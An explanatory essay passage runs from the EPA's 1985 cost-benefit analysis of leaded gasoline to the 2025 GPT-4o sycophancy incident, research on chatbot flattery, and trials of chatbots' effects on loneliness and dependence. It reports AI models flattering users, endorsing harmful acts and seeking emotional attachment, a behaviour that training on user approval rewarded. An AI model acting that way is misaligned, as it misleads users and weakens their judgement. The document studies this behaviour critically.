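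The table gives the benefits and costs in billions of 1983 dollars, assuming the rule would stop 80% of the misuse of leaded fuel from 1986. The right-hand column is the sum of the eight yearly figures, which are rounded here.

| | 1986 | 1985–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's medical care and schooling | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Less pollution from ruined converters | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 0.9 | 5.8 |
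| Fuel economy | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| **Benefits without blood pressure** | **1.9** | **11.9** |
| Refining costs | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| **Net benefits without blood pressure** | **1.3** | **8.3** |
| Lower blood pressure in men (not relied on) | 5.9 | 38.3 |

Benefits were therefore more than three times the costs. Schwartz and colleagues discounted future years at 10%, which reduced the net benefit to $5.9 billion. When the EPA (1985) announced the limits, it rounded this figure to $6 billion.

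The largest benefit the agency relied on was lower vehicle maintenance costs. Lead corroded exhaust systems, fouled spark plugs and spoiled engine oil, and removing most of it from gasoline would save drivers about $17 for every 10,000 miles. These savings exceeded the extra cost of refining, so the rule would have saved money overall even if lead had been harmless to people.

The figure for children was much narrower than it looks. The EPA expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 µg/dL in 1986, the level at which the CDC now advised further testing. It allowed $900 for each child's medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching, averaged over all of them:

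172,000 × ($900 + $2,600) ≈ $602 million

This total left out any child whose blood lead fell from 24 to 14 µg/dL, and any permanent loss of ability that medicine and extra lessons could not repair. Yet the EPA expected 1.7 million fewer children to exceed 15 µg/dL that year. Bernard Goldstein, who ran the agency's research, said in the EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) that he thought lead probably did affect IQ at these levels, but that the EPA had given the effect no dollar value because it was not proven. The calculation that justified removing lead included almost no value for what researchers now understand to be the main harm of leaded gasoline.

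This cautious accounting made the result hard to attack, because the industry could dispute the science on low-level lead without changing any of the figures. But it worked only because the other benefits, such as less damage to spark plugs, happened to be so large. Without them, the benefits to children would have roughly equalled the cost in 1986 and fallen below it in later years, and the same method could have made the rule look not worth its cost.

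In the same issue, Goldstein answered Lawrence Blanchard of Ethyl, who had said that in over 60 years no one had found "a single person" with identifiable health effects from lead in the air. Goldstein said that nobody could point to a poisoned child and blame gasoline alone, but that the child would have been less sick without it.

### The evidence the EPA left out

The table's last row is by far the largest. Two studies based on NHANES II had just reported that blood pressure in adult men rose with blood lead, with no apparent threshold. Schwartz and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the subject, estimated that in 1986 the rule would prevent 1.8 million cases of high blood pressure among men aged 40 to 59, and 5,350 heart attacks, 1,115 strokes and 5,160 deaths among white men in that age group. They valued each death prevented at $1 million, near the bottom of the range the EPA recommended.

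The agency published these figures but declined to base its decision on them, because other scientists had not had time to examine the studies. Goldstein noted that the relationship appeared in men but not in women, and that studies of thousands of lead workers with blood lead levels of 40 to 60 µg/dL had not generally found more heart attacks and strokes. He called a causal role for lead "still an unproven contention".

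Leaving out the blood-pressure studies did not change the 1985 rule. The EPA had compared several limits between 0.10 and 0.50 grams, and net benefits were highest at 0.10 whether or not it counted the blood-pressure benefits. The omission may have mattered more for the ban the agency was considering for as early as 1988, because the agency planned to weigh the blood-pressure evidence in that decision. The United States did not ban leaded fuel for road vehicles until 1996. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a later review, lists high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke among the consequences of lead in adults.

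The EPA also hesitated over a ban because a little lead protects the valve seats of some older engines. There was little evidence that unleaded fuel would cause much wear. The US Army had run about 7,600 vehicles on it in the 1970s, many of them probably without hardened valve seats, and reported three cases of valve-seat wear. The limit of 0.10 grams left enough lead to protect engines that might need it.

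Between the surveys of 1976–1980 and 1999–2002, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell by 98%. *A Personal Perspective* attributes most of this decline to the removal of lead from gasoline and the rest to reductions of lead in food and paint.

### Counting the loss

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, to childhood lead exposure.

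McFarland and colleagues had blood lead measurements for children only from 1976 onwards, from NHANES II and later rounds of the survey. The most heavily exposed children were born earlier, and nobody had taken a national sample of their blood. The researchers sorted the measured children into seven bands by blood lead level, from under 5 µg/dL to 30 or more, and calculated how the share in each band changed with national consumption of leaded gasoline between 1976 and 1993. The two were closely related, with consumption accounting for 93% of the year-to-year variation in the lowest band. They then used gasoline records to estimate the shares for every year back to 1940.

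The rest was multiplication. They took the middle of each band, applied a loss in IQ based on Lanphear's pooled analysis, and multiplied by the number of people from each birth year who were still alive. The results differ greatly by age:

| Born | Average loss per person (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| 1961–1965 | 4.8 |
| 1966–1970 | 5.9 |
| 1971–1975 | 5.7 |
| Everyone alive in 2015 | 2.6 |

By this estimate, essentially every child born from 1966 to 1975 had more than 5 µg/dL. The average for the whole population is lower because it includes children born after the phase-out and about 17 million people born before 1940, whose exposure the study did not estimate. Without that older group, the average would be about 2.7.

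McFarland and colleagues give the total as 824,097,690 IQ points, but their inputs are much less exact. The figures for the worst years come from a model that assumes a given amount of leaded gasoline produced the same blood lead levels in 1965 as in 1985. This may not be quite right, because lead had built up in city soil by the 1980s. But studies in other countries have found that blood lead rose with gasoline lead by about as much as it later fell. McFarland and colleagues also rely on single blood tests, which miss how long a child's exposure lasted, and they think this makes their estimate of the loss too low. A total of several hundred million points is well supported, but a figure as precise as 824 million is not.

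The estimate of 824 million lost IQ points covers lead from every source, though people often quote it as the harm from leaded gasoline alone. Children's blood also contained lead from paint, pipes, food and smelters, and the survey could not separate these sources. The EPA estimated that gasoline supplied about half of the lead, but halving the IQ loss would not give gasoline's share, because the loss is not proportional to the amount of lead in the blood. By the formula from Lanphear's analysis, a child with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL has lost about 5.0 IQ points compared with a child at 2.4. Lowering the first child's level to 7.5 would recover only 1.9 of those points, and lowering it from 7.5 to 2.4 would recover the other 3.1. Gasoline's share of the loss therefore depends on whether one counts its lead before or after the lead from other sources.

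## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, 2025

The national blood survey revealed the effect of leaded gasoline partly through lucky timing. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, tested its product constantly, yet in April 2025 it released a version with a serious fault that its tests had missed. The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, flatter people. The new version praised weak ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, praise or reassurance, whatever the merits of what the user has said or done.

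OpenAI published two accounts in the week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), adds some details missing from OpenAI's accounts.

### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

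But people also tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI thought that the new signal and the update's other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change had contributed. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

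### What the checks covered

| Check | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Fixed questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly requests from malicious users, plus topics like suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | A small share of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users' | Users liked it |
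| Expert testers | Staff talked to the model and judged its manner | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI therefore chose to trust good metrics over the unease of some testers, which it later called "the wrong call". The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users, and three employees said that the team had set up a channel to discuss this problem. If this account is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's suggests.

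### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

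Users noticed the fault quickly because it was large and sudden, and they could compare the chatbot with the one they had used a week before. They had been less successful at noticing smaller changes. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it described to the public as "more balanced". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the late March update was one of them.

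OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for flattery before each release, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, flattered users less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical document for the release, lists the reduction among the model's main advances. On OpenAI's own test, where a lower score means less flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, according to a passage of the card reproduced in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Early trials with real users found 69% less flattery toward free users and 75% less toward paying ones.

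Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some of them had needed more time to move their work to newer models. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of how many people would have liked it, because only subscribers could choose it.

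### What flattery does to judgement

The cases that reached the newspapers were extreme. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Like the TEL poisonings of 1924, these cases were visible, but they are not enough to establish how far the chatbot was responsible. They are also little help in judging how it affects someone who only wants advice about a quarrel.

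Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that more ordinary situation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than people did. In a set of 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

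The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts that people condemned. They also counted only answers that clearly took a side. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice, though other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, according to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, so the flattery was not limited to the April update.

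They then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot instructed to do one or the other. The table gives the difference between the flattered and the criticised participants, on scales from 1 to 7.

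| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" adviser | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the adviser was an AI changed these effects, even though people trusted an AI less.

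The participants preferred the answers that had this effect. They rated the quality of flattering answers 9 to 15% higher, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

The experiments are good evidence that an adviser's approval changes how people judge themselves, but weaker evidence of how much harm flattery does. They had no neutral adviser for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral answers as approval. The critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap may come from people giving way to a harsh critic. In the live experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers asked about intentions straight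 after a single conversation. It is still unknown whether months of such conversations have a larger effect, or whether people learn to discount the praise.

Another experiment found smaller effects. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to flatter. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails.

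The email result is fairly informative, because the margins of error rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The opinion result is weaker. Each version had about 150 discussions, and people changed their rating in 37% of them. By Lehr's formula, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. The accurate version may also have reduced people's confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% with the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain also cite experiments by other teams in which flattery made political attitudes more extreme and kept novices from correcting misconceptions in a technical task. The effect of flattery probably depends a good deal on the subject, and may be strongest when people are judging their own conduct.

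### A harm that users like

In the same study, the version told to put accuracy first kept to the right answer in 82% of cases when a simulated user pushed back, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Yet people rated it lower for respect, satisfaction and trust. They may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, because the experiment did not separate the two. Either way, a company that chose between these versions by user ratings would have rejected the more accurate one.

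Satisfaction scores can reveal a fault that annoys people, such as a slow or useless answer, but when people enjoy the fault, the score rises as the harm grows. Running the A/B test on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain that they liked the update. Drivers would have rated leaded gasoline highly too, because it stopped their engines from knocking. In both cases, the ratings would leave out some of the people affected, such as the children who breathed the exhaust, or a friend who never gets an apology because ChatGPT flattered the user.

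This argument has a limit, because the complaints in April suggest that people do not want endless flattery. Naveed and Fain's two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time on questions where 50% would be neutral. So user ratings may not push flattery ever higher, but they do discourage companies from reducing it.

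### Flattery in current models

Models released in 2026 still flatter people. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user repeatedly pressed for agreement or praise. The failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

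They also tried to fix the problem with instructions. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut their failure rates for flattery by 24 to 57 percentage points, though Kimi K3 still failed 22% of the time. The instruction also made the models more likely to ignore or dismiss the user's feelings. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth worked better. The table gives the percentage of test conversations that each model failed.

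| Model and instructions | Too flattering | Too cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

The researchers tuned the longer prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that much of the flattery comes from settings that developers can change.

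Most research may also understate how much chatbots flatter the public. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies had tested models mainly through interfaces for software developers. Klem and Peters sent the same questions to four models through both the developer interface and the ordinary app or website, and the consumer version was generally more flattering. In one large exception, they gave DeepSeek both sides of the same conflict separately, and it told both parties that they were not at fault in 82% of cases through the developer interface but in only 43% through the consumer one.

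Researchers measure flattery in different ways, so it is hard to say whether it is rising or falling in general. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in one test and the least sycophantic in another.

### Ten small updates

The April update changed the chatbot abruptly enough for people to notice. A slow drift would be harder to catch. Suppose a company scores its chatbot's flattery on a 100-point scale, and each of ten updates raises the score by 0.3 points. If the company compares each update only with the version before it, using a test that can't detect differences smaller than 1 point, it would miss all ten increases, which add up to 3 points.

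| Update | Change from previous version | Change from original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (passes) | 0.3 (passes) |
| 3 | 0.3 (passes) | 0.9 (passes) |
| 4 | 0.3 (passes) | 1.2 (detected) |
| 10 | 0.3 (passes) | 3.0 (detected) |

All ten updates pass the company's test, but the total shift is 10 × 0.3 = 3 points, three times what the test can detect. The company compares each update only with the version before it, so it treats whatever level it has reached as normal, as Kehoe did with lead in blood. If it compared each update with a fixed early version, the same test would detect the drift at the fourth update. The company could also make the test more sensitive, but by Lehr's formula, detecting a shift of 0.3 points instead of 1 takes (1 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 11 times as many people.

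The example assumes that every update pushes in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.3, the typical shift after ten updates would be only about 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 points. The larger drift in the example needs a steady push in one direction, which training on user approval could supply.

Nobody has shown that ChatGPT drifted in this way, but OpenAI's procedures would have made such drift hard to detect. By May 2025 the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, each combining many small changes that it had often tested separately. When it withdrew the April version, it went back to one that was already too flattering. It later published a comparison of GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the August one. Those comparisons showed improvement, but a series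 of comparisons with recent versions could miss a slow decline.

To compare a new model with a fixed version, the company has to keep the old model running and give both the same new questions, because what people ask also changes. GPT-4o remained available to developers after it left ChatGPT. But if Klem and Peters are right, outsiders who test it there may not get the answers ChatGPT's users got, and only OpenAI could restore the old model with its old settings.

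## Chatbots, loneliness and emotional dependence

OpenAI could test its own model for flattery, but to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers have to study the people who use it. A chatbot may reduce loneliness by keeping a lonely person company or saving a busy one enough time to see friends. It may also increase loneliness by taking up time people would have spent with others, or by answering a question that would otherwise have started a conversation.

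Comparing users with non-users doesn't show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because loneliness may be what leads people to use them. In a French survey by CRÉDOC, a research centre that studies living conditions, 40% of those who used AI for emotional support felt lonely often or always, compared with 18% of everyone else. People with more complaints such as insomnia, nervousness and depression were also more likely to use AI in this way.

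### Taking the chatbot away

One way around the problem is to take AI away from some users, chosen at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on other devices. The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study, which makes people less likely to drop out or to report what they think the researchers want to hear.

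The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the control group, in standard deviations (SDs). The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if going without AI made no difference.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
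| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The average gap in socialising time could be chance, but it widened significantly over the fortnight. Mood and general well-being did not change.

Most of these people had not been using AI for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% explicitly described turning to people for help they would have sought from AI, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

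Removing an exposure can test its effects much as adding it can. When lead in gasoline fell in the late 1970s, the EPA's analysts had to rule out other causes for the fall in blood lead. Zhao and colleagues largely avoided that problem by choosing at random who would stop using chatbots. The method also works when there are hardly any non-users left to study, but it can only reveal effects that reverse quickly. A similar trial with lead would have missed the lost IQ points, because they do not come back when exposure ends. It also misses part of the effect of any ambient exposure, since the participants' friends could keep asking a chatbot things they might otherwise have asked the participants.

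The trial has several weaknesses. Participants reported their own loneliness and knew which group they were in. Of 7,900 people screened, 2,895 were willing to go without AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out anyone who valued it more than that. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Weighting the data to account for the dropouts gave similar results.

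Zhao and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Measuring each person several times made the trial more sensitive, but the result is still imprecise. Based on the p-values, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the drop in loneliness during the two weeks and from 0.03 to 0.30 SD for the drop at follow-up, so the larger figure at follow-up is not evidence that the benefit grew. Not everyone had gone back to their old habits by then, either. The fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the control group did, although ChatGPT's own records showed no significant difference.

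Stopping helped people more if they had held an account for longer, but not if they used ChatGPT for more hours a day. If time spent with AI were displacing friends, one would expect heavier daily users to benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long-standing users may have built AI more deeply into their routines.

An effect of 0.10 SD would be too small for one person to notice with confidence. It would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness down to about the 46th. But if a technology raised everyone's loneliness by that amount and left the spread unchanged, the number of people more than two SDs above the old average would rise from about 23,000 to 29,000 in every million. The arithmetic is the same as for IQ and assumes that the effect is real, lasting and equal for everyone.

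### Adding personal conversations

The largest trial worked in the other direction. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a trial in which half of a sample of French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that those who talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant.

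Fréget and colleagues calculated in advance that the preregistered trial in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026) could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for the results, but a statistically significant effect could still be very small. Participants reported how many days they had complied, because the researchers never saw the conversations.

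The trial also does not separate the effects of talking to AI from those of thinking about one's problems every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out. Keeping a diary might do the same, but the control group did not keep one. The trial is strong evidence against the idea it was designed to test, prescribing daily personal chats with AI to the general public as a cure for loneliness, but weaker evidence about people who use a chatbot for email and recipes.

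### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known trial, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, couldn't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier or more emotionally dependent, because every group used one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, making nine groups of about 109 people.

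On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group that did not use a chatbot. The trial can still compare different ways of using ChatGPT. Among people who spent the same time on it, those who used a voice version ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own, by a similar amount, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

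The randomised trial's most quoted finding was that the heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end. This finding was in effect observational, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user almost 28, and the people who stayed longer may have been those whose month was going badly. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start helps but cannot remove this confounding.

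### Relief that doesn't add up

Some experiments have found that chatbots ease loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; published 2026) studied companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. The published version reports that these apps eased loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief". Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. That result would need to be compared with similar people who didn't use the chatbot, since people who join a programme when they are unusually lonely often feel better later anyway.

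Chatbots may improve people's mood briefly without making them less lonely over time. A trial described in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* covered 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student either texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short journal entry. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, both kinds of texting immediately reduced negative moods. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely after two weeks. Those who texted Sam were as lonely as those who kept the journal.

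*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) similarly reports that a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health. The trial assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days with either the chatbot or word games. Both trials were too small to provide much evidence about modest effects. The table applies Lehr's formula to the size of each group.

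| Trial | People per group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily personal AI chats, France | about 6,200 | 0.05 |
| Fourteen days or one day without AI | about 310 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot, fellow student or journal | about 100 | 0.40 |
| Companion chatbot or word games | about 90 | 0.42 |

The formula assumes a single measurement of each person, so it somewhat understates the sensitivity of trials that measured people repeatedly. Even so, the two smallest trials would probably have missed an effect of 0.10 SD in either direction.

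### Liking less and wanting more

A person can become attached to a chatbot without becoming lonelier. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, treated a chatbot's friendliness as a dose. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation with one version.

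People found the friendlier versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. Each week they reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, and the increase was steeper with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to habits in which people want something more while enjoying it less. After four weeks, they found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

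Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderately friendly versions of the chatbot, and the most effusive version put people off. A developer who wanted users to come back would therefore do best with a chatbot that was warm but not gushing. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from the unadjusted Llama to the friendliest version.

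Sadness at losing a daily conversation is a mild form of dependence, and much of the rise came in the last week, when participants knew their access was about to end. The trial shows that attachment can grow from a few minutes of use a day, and that first impressions of a friendly chatbot poorly predict how much people will enjoy it after a month. It does not show that anyone gave up a friend for the chatbot.

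### Following people for a year

Only observational studies have lasted much longer than a month. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore more convincing than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. The study was exploratory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots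 Are Like Potato Chips*.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, those still using the chatbots intensively or for companionship spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. These links were weak, and the amount of chatbot use at the start did not by itself predict well-being a year later. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so a person whose friends had moved away might show the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second.

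Another Stanford study found lower well-being among companion users who had few human ties and sought emotional support from chatbots, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people who used the companion app Replika wrote more about their relationships on Reddit than comparison groups did, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

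News reports can present such links as causal. In October 2026 a medical review linked extensive emotional use of chatbots to severe outcomes, including self-harm, but also noted short-term benefits. The headline on the report by Harrison Dupré (2026), *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, was that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms".

### What 0.15% of users means

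The largest numbers come from OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* worked out what the percentages mean in people:

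| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show several signs. The numbers also depend heavily on how accurately software flags conversations. Suppose that 0.05% of users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 by mistake. The total would match the 560,000 in the table, but the true figure would be 400,000. OpenAI gives the similar example of a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is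 very accurate.

A more basic problem is that the estimates cover only ChatGPT users. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any week even if ChatGPT did not exist. The next table shows what OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million would mean at three invented rates for otherwise similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

| Weekly rate among comparable non-users | Expected cases among 800 million | Difference among ChatGPT users |
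|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 800,000 | 400,000 more |
| 0.15% | 1.2 million | none |
| 0.20% | 1.6 million | 400,000 fewer |

The 1.2 million people could thus be evidence of harm, of no effect or of a benefit. Chance is hardly an issue with so many users. By Columbia's rule of thumb, about 4,400 extra cases would stand out against an expected 1.2 million, but nobody knows the expected number. OpenAI can't work it out from its own records, because they cover only users. Researchers would have to ask users and non-users the same questions, or compare their medical records, and then account for distressed people seeking out chatbots. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, liken using platform data alone to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

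Emotional reliance on ChatGPT is different because the rate among non-users is zero by definition. The useful question is whether the 1.2 million people are worse off than they would be without ChatGPT. Some may have replaced friends with a chatbot, and others may have had nobody to talk to before.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of answers that fell short of its standards by about 65% in conversations about suicide and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. These figures measure what ChatGPT wrote. They are a reason to expect better outcomes for users, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer users came to harm.

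### What a study of adolescents would need

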